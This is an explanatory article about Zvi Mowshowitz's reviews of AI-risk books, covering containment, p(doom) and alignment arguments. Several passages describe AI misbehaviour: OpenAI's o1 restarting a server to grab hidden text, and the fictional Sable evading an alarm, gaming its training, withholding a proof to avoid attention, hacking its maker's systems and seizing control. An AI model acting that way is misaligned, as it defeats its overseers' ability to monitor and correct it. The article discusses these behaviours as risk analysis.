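# Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of books on AI and AI risk, 2023–2025

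## Who Zvi Mowshowitz is and how he reviews books

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers developments in artificial intelligence (AI) each week. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose, largely online movement of people who try to reason better under uncertainty and who began discussing the dangers of advanced AI well before most of the public did. He mostly publishes commentary on the news, but occasionally reviews a book at length. His reviews of Nate Silver's *On the Edge* in 2024 and of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 set out much of what he thinks about whether humanity will survive AI.

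### From card tournaments to AI

Mowshowitz has a mathematics degree from Columbia University and first became known for playing Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which players build their own decks and compete for prize money. He debuted on the game's professional circuit in 1998, won the team world championship with the United States in 1999, and won the Pro Tour event in Tokyo in 2001. He earned just over $140,000 from tournaments and entered the game's Hall of Fame in 2007.

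He also bet on sports, worked for the gambling industry in Las Vegas and traded at Jane Street, a New York trading firm. He co-founded and ran MetaMed, a company that analysed medical research and closed in 2015, and in 2020 he was developing a digital card game called Emergents. He founded Balsa Research, a small think tank that campaigns on American shipping law, housing and environmental review. He numbers his weekly AI posts, and number 72 came out on 11 July 2024, so the series must have begun in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

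In *Book Review: On the Edge: The Fundamentals* (2024), Mowshowitz describes himself and Silver, the election forecaster, as "classic cases of learning probability for gambling reasons" who later applied it to things that matter. After Congress added restrictions on online gambling to a port-security bill in 2006, Silver lost his living as an online poker player, and Mowshowitz found it far harder to bet on sports in America.

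Mowshowitz explains in *Book Review: On the Edge: The Gamblers* (2024) that sports betting gives a person a gut feel for small differences in probability. American bookmakers commonly price an even match at −110, meaning the bettor stakes $110 to win $100. At that price, a bettor has to win 110 times in 210, or 52.4% of the time, to break even. Someone who wins half the time loses an average of $5 per bet, while someone who wins 55% of the time makes $5.50. Mowshowitz did not learn this feel from poker, where a mistake of that size costs little and the player rarely finds out about it.

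Mowshowitz recalls that traders at Jane Street talked openly about which events they were sad or happy about, and which they *ought* to be sad about. The idea was that emotional reactions train the brain, so a trader should feel bad about a poor decision even when it made money. He also separates the quality of a forecast from its outcome. On the evening of 11 September 2024, one prediction market, PredictIt, had Kamala Harris ahead 55 to 45 in the presidential race, while another, Polymarket, had the race even. Mowshowitz thought PredictIt had the better price, and added that the election result would not settle which market was right. Donald Trump won, an outcome that PredictIt's price had put at 45%.

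Mowshowitz has long practice at thinking in probabilities, which bears on how much weight his estimates about AI deserve. A sports bettor places hundreds of bets and learns from the results whether his odds were good. Nobody gets that feedback on human extinction, so Mowshowitz's practice doesn't show whether his estimate of that risk is well calibrated.

Mowshowitz's years of betting also led him to think that in most situations too much risk does more damage than too little. Gamblers use the Kelly criterion to decide what share of their money to stake if they want it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet that pays *b* dollars per dollar staked and wins with probability *p*, the share is *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*. A bettor with a 55% chance at −110 should stake about 5.5% of the bankroll. Staking half the Kelly amount still gets roughly three quarters of the growth, while staking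 double gets roughly none. Mowshowitz would much rather bet half the Kelly amount than double it.

He also sorts risks by how bad the worst case is. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, told Silver that a person who never misses a flight is spending too much time in airports. Mowshowitz agrees that catching flights should be a calculated risk, since the upside and the downside are both limited. But he points out that nobody would tell a person they aren't skydiving enough because they are still alive, and he adds in a parenthesis that the same applies to building sufficiently advanced AIs.

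### Harm from today's AI and loss of control

The AI in that joke is a superintelligence, which Mowshowitz uses in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to mean an AI smarter and more capable than humans. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, and an AI that pursues something else is misaligned. Misalignment can happen because developers train an AI on huge amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They can test its outputs, but they have little ability to explain in detail why it produced one answer and not another.

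Mowshowitz worries mainly about superintelligence. He expects weaker AI to cause trouble too, and deepfakes and job losses might get ugly, but people can see that damage and respond to it. If AI never reaches superintelligence, he writes, "we can probably muddle through all that." If a superintelligence escaped human control, nobody could respond, so whatever method its makers relied on to control it would have to work the first time.

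Mowshowitz knows that the line between the two is less clear than this suggests. In the 2025 review he adds his own worry that nobody knows when people will come to depend on AI too heavily to turn back. This could happen while the systems still do what their users ask and fall short of superintelligence.

Mowshowitz had worked through a related problem a year earlier in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024), where he asks what happens after researchers have solved alignment, a stage he calls Phase 2. Suppose everyone owns a very capable AI that does what its owner wants. A company that lets its AI make the decisions will beat one that waits for human approval, and the same goes for individuals and countries. Each then has a reason to hand over more decisions, and people gradually lose control even though no AI disobeyed. By "loss of control," then, he doesn't mean only a machine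 rebelling. To prevent this outcome, people would have to agree on a way to intervene in that competition without wrecking what they care about, which he thinks looks hard.

### His own odds

People in this field often summarize their view as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These figures can be hard to compare because some people give an overall probability and others assume that someone builds superintelligence, which can produce a very different number from the same beliefs.

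In December 2023 Mowshowitz published an article in Vox headlined "We're still in a fight for survival when it comes to AI safety". By 2024 he was giving conditional odds for particular futures, using a scale from Silver's book. Silver rates inventions from 1 to 10 by their impact, with each step up meaning ten times the impact. Cars, electricity and the internet are 8s. A 10 starts a new epoch for the planet, as AI would if it took over humanity's dominant position.

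If AI stalled at level 7, Mowshowitz gave a better than 90% chance that its effects would be at least substantially good, though he thought AI had already gone too far to stop there. At level 8, he gave a better than 70% chance that they would be extraordinarily good. Silver's chart splits the outcomes at level 10 evenly between good and bad, but Mowshowitz thought the odds were "definitely against us". In the scenarios he imagined where people survived a 10, at least one thing, and usually several, went much better than he expected. He thought humanity was still "drawing live", a poker term for a hand that can still win. But he attributed a large part of that chance to the possibility that his reasoning was wrong or that he had missed something important.

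Mowshowitz was optimistic about AI that remained a technology, even an enormously important one, and pessimistic about AI as a successor to humans. He expected the second kind, and thought any substantial advance beyond the next generation of models would probably take AI to level 10. He considered alignment probably very difficult, though not as close to impossible as Yudkowsky considers it.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything close to current techniques, under anything like present conditions, everyone dies. In his 2025 review, Mowshowitz agrees, except that he says everyone "probably" dies. Taken alone, that commits him only to a probability above 50% that everyone dies if superintelligence is built under those conditions.

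An interview page from 2025 lists his p(doom) as 70%. If that figure is unconditional, the two statements are consistent. The overall probability of doom is the chance that someone builds superintelligence times the chance of doom if they do, plus the remaining risk if nobody does, which Mowshowitz thinks is small. His conditional risk would therefore have to be around 70% or higher. If he thought there was an 85% chance of someone building it, for example, the conditional risk would be about 82%. He does not give these calculations himself, but they suggest that his "probably" means well above 50%, though well short of the near certainty in the book's title.

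### The reviews

Mowshowitz's writing about books comes in several forms, and the differences matter to anyone quoting him. Some pieces are full reviews, with "Book Review" in the title. Others discuss one idea from a book, or collect what other people said about it, and his weekly posts take up the news in short passages. The pieces from 2024 and 2025 that deal with books on AI are these:

- *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024), a companion piece on one concept from *On the Edge*, which he published ahead of the full review.
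- *Book Review: On the Edge: The Fundamentals* (September 2024), the first of four planned parts, on the book's general ideas about risk.
- *Book Review: On the Edge: The Gamblers* (September 2024), on poker, sports betting and casinos. The plan in the first part was to follow it with *The Business* and then *The Future*, the part on AI.
- *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a full review in a single post.
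- *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his second roundup of other people's responses to the book.

*On the Edge* covers gambling, venture capital and cryptocurrency as well as AI. It is included here because its last part concerns AI and existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. In the companion piece, Mowshowitz wrote in a note to prediction markets that the post alone did not count as a review.

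### How he works through a book

Near the top of his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Mowshowitz says that he considers it the best long explanation of their case, and that his review condenses it much further, changes the style somewhat and adds some of his own perspective. He goes through the book roughly in order under his own headings, such as "Intelligence Lets You Do All The Things", quoting passages with their page numbers and then answering them. For example, he replies "Yes. Yes they should" when Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether someone ought to start on the problem right away.

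Mowshowitz does the same in his review of *On the Edge*, but warns that he reorders quotations when it improves the flow, adds paragraph breaks and gives Kindle locations instead of page numbers. He also explains that he can skip the basics and argue about details because his subscribers already know much of the material, whereas Silver had to start from the beginning for a general audience.

Those arguments are often the best part of his reviews. Silver places the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s on his scale, level with credit cards. Mowshowitz didn't believe this, so he polled his readers, comparing the blockchain with inventions that Silver had rated a 6. The blockchain lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. He also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to value the time that microwave ovens have saved, and compared its answer of $4.5 trillion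 with a total cryptocurrency market of about $2 trillion. A poll of his own readers and a chatbot's estimate are rough evidence, but they were enough to show that Silver needed to justify the ranking.

He reviews scientific studies the same way. In the Iowa Gambling Task, volunteers draw cards from several decks while researchers record their physical stress responses. Some decks carry occasional large penalties and lose money on average. A stress response to those decks might mean that people react physically to a losing bet before they consciously recognize it. Mowshowitz objects that those decks are both riskier and worse on average, and that a player who has just drawn a large penalty consciously knows about the risk. He suggests varying risk and average payoff separately to see which one the stress response tracks.

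The 2025 review contains fewer disputes of this kind and more additions. He supplies "orthogonality", the usual term for the idea that a mind's intelligence does not determine its aims, and notes that the book makes the point without using the word. He also takes up a question that he says the book does not ask. Because he restates so much of the book in his own voice, an unattributed sentence in the review may be a summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, his own opinion, or both. He usually signals his own opinion with "I", as when he reports their position and adds that he agrees. Someone who quotes a sentence without that signal can easily attribute to him a view he was only reporting.

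Mowshowitz has connections to some of the writers he reviews. He sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit from the same rationalist circles as Yudkowsky. He also discloses that Silver interviewed him for *On the Edge*, though the book does not quote him. He says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was not written for people like him, which makes it hard for him to judge how well it would persuade a newcomer.

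Mowshowitz judges other reviewers first on whether they engaged with a book's main claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deeply flawed but worth heeding. Mowshowitz complains in *More Reactions* that Marcus repeats several common misunderstandings, but he still calls the piece "quite a good review" because Marcus did not let his disagreements distract from the book's central premise.

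## 2023 and 2024: The Coming Wave and On the Edge

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was running a newer one, Inflection AI, when he published *The Coming Wave* in September 2023. Mowshowitz discussed the book in his weekly posts, working from Suleyman's public statements, an essay, a podcast interview and notes on the text. These comments are much less thorough than his later page-by-page reviews, and several are about things Suleyman wrote elsewhere.

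### Suleyman's case for containment

"Containment" is Suleyman's word for keeping powerful technologies under human control. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he says people should always be able to slow a technology down, and perhaps stop it. He is far from sure that they can. Boston notes in a review of *The Coming Wave* that its opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible".

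Suleyman and his co-writer, the technology journalist Bhaskar, start from the history of inventions. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, so they spread, and people find uses for them that the inventors never expected. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because they are expensive, hard to make and frightening enough that governments signed treaties to limit them. Few of these obstacles apply to AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Suleyman gives four reasons why they are hard to contain: a small group can do disproportionate damage, the technologies improve very fast, they have a huge range of good and bad uses, and they can increasingly act without a person directing them.

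Hardly anyone has a reason to hold back, either. A government that slows its AI research has to worry that a rival won't. Companies expect enormous profits, scientists build their reputations by publishing, and everyone can point to diseases the technology might cure. They might all be safer if they slowed down together, but any one of them that did so alone would lose out.

Suleyman thinks that failure could take two forms. If dangerous tools spread freely, someone may eventually use them to start a pandemic or cripple a country's infrastructure. A government determined to prevent this might watch everyone all the time, which would replace the catastrophe with a surveillance state. He also rejects giving up on new technology, because he thinks societies need it to maintain their living standards. He therefore looks for a narrow path between catastrophe and surveillance, and proposes ten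 steps towards it:

1. Fund a very large programme of technical safety research, including work on what Publishers Weekly's review of *The Coming Wave* quotes as a "bulletproof off switch".
2. Audit advanced systems so that outsiders know what they can do.
3. Use choke points, such as the handful of companies that can make advanced chips, to buy time.
4. Get the critics of a technology to help build it.
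5. Find forms of company that serve a purpose besides profit.
6. Strengthen governments, and have them license the most advanced AI.
7. Negotiate international treaties.
8. Encourage developers to report their failures openly, as airlines do.
9. Build popular movements that demand these changes.
10. Keep all of this going at once, for as long as the technology exists.

Few of these steps would do much alone. Audits don't help if nobody can act on the results, and one country's licences don't bind a developer in another. Suleyman hopes the steps will reinforce one another. Other reviewers doubted that they would. A review of *The Coming Wave* from Air University, the US Air Force's education arm, objected that Suleyman overstates the threat and then offers options he admits are unrealistic. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, found the book informative and bold but "ultimately unsatisfying".

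Suleyman expected some readers to dismiss the warning without considering it. He calls this "pessimism aversion", and said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that he had encountered it throughout his career.

Superintelligence plays only a small part in Suleyman's argument. At the time, he considered the debate about it a distraction from nearer problems. He proposed asking instead whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online retail business. An AI with that ability would upset the economy whether or not it was smarter than people in general.

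That position is hard to reconcile with his own forecast. He told Marketplace that a machine able to replicate human intelligence could arrive within three years. That same week, commenting on someone else's timeline, Mowshowitz argued that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take much less time than reaching human-level AI had. If both were right, superintelligence was only a few years away, and anyone planning for the 2020s had to plan for it.

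### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz first mentioned *The Coming Wave* in *AI #25* (2023), a few weeks before the book came out. He took the phrase "the containment problem" as a big hint that Suleyman's silence about alignment was no accident. He had only the book's homepage and some public statements to go on, and said people should wait for the book before judging it.

His suspicion was about half right. The first of the ten steps is research into making AI systems safe and controllable, including alignment. But most of the other nine are about who gets to build or use a technology and who supervises those people. These steps would be needed even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

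By early September Mowshowitz had seen notes on the book. He thought it matched what Suleyman had said on the podcast, except that it was written for a general audience, conspicuously left out extinction and played down even some of the lesser dangers. "Left out" is a little too strong, because Suleyman mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of humans facing a smarter AI with gorillas facing humans, and accepts that a superintelligence might be impossible to contain, though he doesn't make this the book's focus. The Bayesian Investor blog's review of *The Coming Wave* quotes his warning of "an existential threat to nation-states", which concerns the survival of states rather than humanity. The blogger also found him mostly vague about what failure would look like.

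The difference changes what containment has to achieve. Limiting how many people have a powerful AI makes everyone safer if the danger is that a terrorist gets hold of one, but one company with excellent security and good intentions could still cause a disaster if the danger is the AI itself.

Mowshowitz made this point in criticizing an essay on governing AI that Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote for *Foreign Affairs*. Mowshowitz complained that the essay focused on proliferation, the spread of dangerous systems to more people, and not on development. As far as he could tell, Suleyman did not believe in extinction risk, except perhaps through human misuse, but wanted strict worldwide regulation anyway. Mowshowitz couldn't see how anyone could hold that view of the risk on reflection, but allowed that the policy was not obviously wrong for someone who did.

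The objection fits the dangers that Suleyman and Bremmer name (cybercriminals, state-sponsored groups and lone attackers) better than it fits their remedies. They want oversight of the entire supply chain, from making chips to training models, and a regulator who can inspect training is already regulating development. But they give that regulator no reason to stop a company with good security from training a model that nobody knows how to control.

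Suleyman and Bremmer also put the core of their case under the heading "too powerful to pause", which Mowshowitz thought accepted defeat. The essay's premise is that the United States and China, "rightly or wrongly", see AI as a contest only one of them can win. Mowshowitz replied that each country points to the other to justify racing, while hardly anyone checks whether the other would refuse a deal or tries to change its mind. This seems a fair criticism of the heading but less fair to the essay as a whole, since Mowshowitz acknowledges that Suleyman and Bremmer later say any solution has to bring both countries to the table.

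He had a similar complaint about their reliance on AI companies. Early in the essay, they seemed to want every dangerous AI lab to cooperate voluntarily, including labs that did not exist yet, which he considered much harder to achieve than cooperation between governments. He then noticed that they mostly back away from this, and they do write that states should always keep a final veto.

In the same post he quoted Yudkowsky's argument that companies that accept safety rules lose business to those that ignore them, so even well-meaning companies will cooperate only if they expect the government to punish those that break the rules. Yudkowsky's first step was to keep all future top-end AI chips in data centres under international monitoring. This resembles Suleyman's third step, but Suleyman wanted to buy time for his other nine steps, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares later called for a ban.

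Mowshowitz also questioned Suleyman's motives. Inflection had raised about as much money as Anthropic and expected a huge supply of computing power, yet it did not seem to be hiring even the minimal safety team that Mowshowitz thought it needed for everyday problems. Suleyman meanwhile warned that "naïve open source" would almost certainly cause catastrophe within 20 years. Rules against releasing models openly would hurt some of Inflection's competitors, and Mowshowitz thought self-interest was a more likely explanation for this warning than for the safety statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Job advertisements are weak evidence about a company's existing staff, and a self-interested argument can still be correct. But the tension between Suleyman's warnings and Inflection's plans was real enough that 80,000 Hours asked him directly whether it was dangerous for his company to train models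 far larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

In the week *The Coming Wave* came out, Mowshowitz made his most useful point about containment, though not in reply to Suleyman. He wrote that a sufficiently dangerous technology leaves two options: do the surveillance and enforcement needed to limit who has it, or do what is needed to control how people use it. For human-level AI, he strongly expected limiting access to violate freedom less. A government that limits access can concentrate on the few organisations able to train the most powerful models, while it would have to watch everyone if everyone had a copy.

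This turns Suleyman's dilemma into an argument for acting early, since the amount of surveillance needed depends on how far the technology has spread. The argument works only while training a dangerous model takes a large, visible amount of hardware. If better algorithms let someone train one in a small private data centre, limiting access also means watching a great many people. Mowshowitz added that the comparison assumes researchers have solved alignment. Otherwise, he thought, giving anyone access to such a system would be fatal unless they treated it as a threat and kept it thoroughly contained.

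Mowshowitz was still glad that Suleyman had spoken up. He called a lot of Suleyman's thinking on the podcast very good and his openness refreshing, and said he wanted more of it. His comments on the book itself covered only its audience and its omissions.

### The AI chapters of On the Edge

Mowshowitz reviewed Nate Silver's *On the Edge* (2024) much more closely. Silver divides part of American society into the River (people who take calculated risks and think in probabilities) and the Village (the mostly left-of-centre world of government, media and universities). Mowshowitz gave his overall judgement in the first part of his review and his detailed corrections on AI in the last.

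Mowshowitz liked the gambling chapters best. He knew gambling well and never caught Silver getting it wrong. This was the reverse of the experience behind Gell-Mann amnesia, in which people notice a newspaper's mistakes about a subject they know well but still trust it on everything else.

This didn't carry over to Silicon Valley. Mowshowitz thought that Silver believed too much of what insiders told him about venture capital, and that his history of OpenAI was essentially the "party line" of Sam Altman, its chief executive. But he called Silver's choice of interviewees excellent. They included Altman, Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He also didn't think Silver had made technical mistakes about AI.

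Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the discussion of existential risk felt "extremely abrupt and cut off", unlike the rest of the book, while Silver spent a good deal of time on the danger that technology would stagnate without AI. He made allowances for this because the book was already long and newcomers need a lot of background before the arguments about extinction make sense.

Mowshowitz loved one part of these chapters, Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which rates inventions from 1 to 10. He thought it showed better than other methods that many, perhaps most, disagreements about AI risk are really about how capable AI will become.

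A p(doom) hides this, because it combines the chance that AI reaches level 10 with the chance that things then go badly. Suppose two people both accept Silver's even odds of things going badly at level 10 and ignore the risk at lower levels. If one gives AI a 10% chance of reaching level 10 and the other gives it 90%, their p(doom)s are 5% and 45%, even though they agree about how dangerous a level-10 AI would be. Mowshowitz wanted people who expected AI to stop at about 8 to say so, and to say whether they would worry if it went further.

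Mowshowitz and Silver also disagreed about the odds at level 10, so capability doesn't explain all their differences. Mowshowitz was also unusually confident that AI would reach that level. He thought the models of 2024 already guaranteed an 8, and expected about 8.5 once people had made them cheaper and learned to use them well. In his Twitter poll, only 45% agreed that GPT-5-level models would be enough for an 8. He expected anything substantially better to reach 10, because even a 9 would probably either be a superintelligence or help people build one.

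He called this "mind-numbingly obvious", which is not an argument, and he acknowledged that some of the people he disagreed with were clearly intelligent. He listed more than 30 of their reasons for doubting that AI would transform the world. He found most of them absurd, especially the claim that something much smarter than a human couldn't accomplish anything very impressive. But he took seriously the possibility that AI progress was near the top of an S-curve, where each improvement takes more resources than the last. AI companies said they saw no sign of this, but he gave their statements no weight. He expected to learn a lot from the first GPT-5-level models, or from a long delay in their arrival.

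The same post has a shorter list of reasons why even a level-10 AI might turn out fine. The mistake that bothered him most was to describe one disaster, find a step that seems unlikely, and conclude that all will be well, even though things could still go badly in other ways. Another argument on the list is that people have to gamble on AI because the alternatives are worse, and so should act as if it will go well.

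Silver accepted the first half of that argument but not the second. He held that existential risk is obviously real if AI keeps advancing, but that simply not proceeding isn't an acceptable option for now. Mowshowitz called this "incomplete but eminently reasonable". In his post on the scale, Mowshowitz wrote that it had once seemed plausible that humanity would decline to build a level-10 AI because it didn't want the consequences. By 2024 he considered that a dim hope, though he still thought people should consider trying to postpone building one until they were ready.

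## 2025: the argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about superintelligence before today's leading AI companies existed, and Soares was its president. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

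Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using techniques and an understanding of AI similar to today's. The book's title omits those two conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when anyone will build a superintelligence, and a reader could accept their thesis while hoping that researchers will one day find a safe method.

Mowshowitz agrees with the claim in the book's title, except that he would add "probably" before "dies". In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025), the first of his two roundups, he puts Yudkowsky's confidence at about 98% and calls that extreme, though "a lot less absurd than 2%". He concludes that building a superintelligence under these conditions is very unwise even if everyone would only probably die.

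### What a trained AI would want

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into the ability to predict what will happen and the ability to steer events towards a chosen outcome. How well a mind steers is separate from which outcome it wants. A driver who ends up at a supermarket has succeeded if he wanted groceries and failed if he was trying to reach an emergency room. This separation is called orthogonality, and it means that an AI won't become kinder just by becoming cleverer.

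Mowshowitz thinks this definition of intelligence fits an ideal mind better than it fits people. He writes that people mostly predict and seldom steer, following habits and letting things play out much as a language model produces the next likely word. He borrows the idea from the writer Sarah Constantin, who argued in 2019 that humans who aren't concentrating are not general intelligences. He thinks a mind with limited time and memory is right to set up good habits, follow them automatically and occasionally adjust them. But he expects a sufficiently advanced mind to steer deliberately all the time.

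Developers train a large AI model by starting with a huge array of random numbers and applying gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers step by step so that the model's outputs score better. They train it first on a mass of general data, then on a smaller, more specific set. The finished model works, but nobody wrote its goals into it, and its makers can't read them off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to studying a person's DNA, from which an expert might predict blue eyes but not much about how the person will behave. A model also doesn't have to think like a human to predict human language. Mowshowitz points out that imagining yourself in someone's place works well only if you already resemble them.

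Yudkowsky and Soares define "wanting" as behaviour, so a model trained this way can have aims whether or not it feels anything. By this definition, the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win because it keeps finding winning moves whatever its opponent does. In Mowshowitz's restatement, a skill is useless unless something makes the model use it, so training that rewards the skill also rewards a "proto-want" to use it. Since training on one task affects behaviour on others, he expects this drive to spread to tasks in general. His example is OpenAI's o1, in a hacking exercise whose goal was to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a server. The server was accidentally switched off, so o1 found a way to start it that also returned the text directly.

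Mowshowitz explains why these drives are unlikely to be the ones the makers intended. The makers want Y, but they can't train on Y itself, so they train on X, an approximation they can score. Training produces a bundle of drives, A, B, C, D and E, that together result in X under training conditions, rather than making X itself the model's goal. When conditions change, A may no longer lead to X, but the model will still pursue A.

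Suppose a company wants an assistant that gives true and useful answers, and trains it on answers that human raters score highly. The model might acquire drives to please the reader, sound confident, finish every task, imitate good examples and get the facts right. As long as the raters can check the facts, all five drives lead to high scores. But if a user asks something nobody can check, the drive to please may favour a confident falsehood. The company has then missed its target twice, because it trained for ratings instead of truth, and the model learned drives that only tended to earn good ratings.

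Mowshowitz thinks correcting only the second mistake wouldn't be enough. If a sufficiently capable system efficiently maximized exactly X, he thinks that would almost always end badly too, because X was never quite what anyone wanted. Small errors in the system's drives make this worse. He says that a more reliable method may exist, but that nobody knows one that uses only gradient descent and other current techniques.

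Human evolution is the standard example of the problem. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but it gave people tastes and desires that led to descendants in the conditions of the time, not a constant focus on having as many descendants as possible. People later became clever enough to invent ice cream and birth control, which satisfy those desires without leading to more descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to get worse as AI improves, because greater intelligence made these inventions possible.

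The economist Robin Hanson objected that a mind's training must allow some prediction of what it will want later. Mowshowitz replied that nobody had denied this. He is right about what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, which is only that training reveals little about what a mind will want in other conditions. But their comparison between evolution and AI training has another weakness. Developers can test a model, notice a bad drive and train it again, whereas evolution had no intentions and couldn't check its results. How much this helps depends on whether tests of a weaker AI reveal what a superintelligence would do.

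### Why people would not survive

An AI with strange drives wouldn't have to dislike people to kill them. Mowshowitz argues that people would almost certainly not be the *best* way for it to get what it wants. It could build machines that work better than people do, and it could get more from using people's atoms than from trading with them. If it wanted something like a pet, it could design a better one. It would also have a reason not to leave people alone, because they might start a nuclear war or build a rival superintelligence.

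Mowshowitz warns against asking whether an AI would try to kill people, because he expects their deaths to be a side effect. He thinks Gary Marcus made this mistake when Marcus argued that existing AIs had shown no malice. In *More Reactions*, Mowshowitz replied that humans destroy plenty of things they are indifferent to, and even things they like, when those things are in the way.

A reader commenting on that post gave a more practical reason for an AI to spare people. A superintelligence would run on chips that wear out, and making new ones takes a worldwide supply chain and the knowledge of millions of workers, so an AI that killed them would also destroy itself. The list in Mowshowitz's review includes the reply that the AI could create machines to replace the workers, but it doesn't address how long that would take. Until then the AI would need people, although it could still take control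 from them.

### The Sable scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle of the book to a story about one way this could happen. A fictional company, Galvanic, trains an AI called Sable. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes the main technical details in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable has long-term memory and mostly reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words. It also performs better when it runs on more machines, which Galvanic's scientists call parallel scaling. It thinks for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for large AI models, and produces over a trillion of these lists. If each were worth one English word, a human would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

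Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and tested its safeguards on earlier models. But Sable's way of thinking changes so much during the run that an alarm fails to go off. Galvanic will train Sable further on its answers to a set of mathematical problems, so Sable solves some of them in a way that will reinforce the thoughts it wants to keep. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, but holds back because a proof would attract too much attention. Later it breaks into Galvanic's systems to replace a smaller model with one of its own choosing, and builds a specialized AI for biomedicine. A pandemic follows, and Sable uses the virus to justify taking over.

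Mowshowitz identifies three "hard steps" where a reader could reasonably object. The most important is that all the copies of Sable work together to gather resources for some further goal. The second is that Sable gets well ahead of other AIs, which it does by learning to act as one mind. Mowshowitz accepts that the story would look different if Sable had equally capable rivals. Finally, people must fail to understand what is happening in time to organize a response. He expects that many people would suspect something, but that it wouldn't matter much. He compares this to leaded petrol, which stayed in use long after clear warning signs appeared because nobody had definitive proof of the harm.

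He thinks the best objection is that superintelligence might never arise. He has less patience with Marcus's complaint that the story is very unlikely because it strings together unlikely events. Sable tries many things at once and has backup plans, so one failure doesn't stop it. If an AI has ten independent plans that each have a 20% chance of working, at least one will work about 89% of the time. That answers Marcus on Sable's tactics, but having more plans doesn't help with the hard steps, such as getting the copies to cooperate, without which there is no single Sable to make the plans.

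Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the book very positively but worried that its story sounded like overly dramatic science fiction and depended too heavily on parallel scaling. Mowshowitz thought Alexander's review was very good, but replied that there is room for both approaches and that Yudkowsky and Soares take care to show that most of the story's details aren't essential. He also saw early signs of parallel scaling in Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system released after Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story. Deep Think works on several lines of reasoning at once, which is still far from the story's 200,000 GPUs acting as one mind.

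The video gives Alexander a better answer. There, Sable runs as many separate copies, reasons in tokens (the pieces of text that current models produce) and adjusts its own numbers, so the plot needs no new architecture. But without parallel scaling, the video loses the book's reason for the copies to act as one, so the audience has to accept that separate copies would cooperate anyway.

Mowshowitz instead finds it unrealistic that Sable has to work hard for its power. He thinks people will probably hand over control with few safeguards and no crisis, and mentions that Albania had already appointed an AI "minister". He says Yudkowsky and Soares made things difficult for Sable because many readers would otherwise object that nobody would be so stupid. He calls the story an engineered form of gradual disempowerment, in which people give up decisions one at a time. He expects people to do much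 the same even if no AI plans it.

This is related to a larger difference between Mowshowitz and the book over how much to worry about a superintelligence that obeys its makers. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that even an obedient superintelligence would be destabilizing at best and possibly fatal. Mowshowitz worries about that a lot, but it seems to him that Yudkowsky and Soares would love to have that problem.

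### One attempt

Engineers normally learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could learn from a failed superintelligence. They compare it to a space probe, which its makers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. They also draw on the Chernobyl disaster, where a fast process with narrow safety margins and feedback loops got out of control, and on computer security, where an attacker looks for the one case in billions that the designers missed. Any scheme for getting a second attempt would itself have to work the first time.

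Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk magazine, objected that if AI improves slowly and continuously, developers will get more than one try. Mowshowitz answered that progress now called slow is still remarkably fast, and that in practice such progress means many warnings followed by a single attempt. Collier stood by her objection in the comments. Mowshowitz conceded part of it elsewhere in the same post, where he called the period in which AIs are as capable as humans, but not far beyond them, "a major source of hope". He expected this period to last years, not decades, but thought even months could help if people used them well.

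He doesn't think much of the current plans for using that time:

- Elon Musk's plan is to build an AI that seeks the truth. Mowshowitz says nobody knows how to do this, and that such an AI would kill everyone anyway.
- OpenAI's "superalignment" plan was to have AI solve the alignment problem. He objects that an AI capable of solving it would already be dangerous.
- AI could also help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He considers this useful but not a strategy.

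His verdicts are brief, and he refers readers to his earlier writing and the book for the full arguments. The objection to superalignment is also hard to reconcile with his hopes for the period of roughly human-level AI. If AIs at that level can do useful safety research but can't take over, people could get some of the benefit that OpenAI was counting on.

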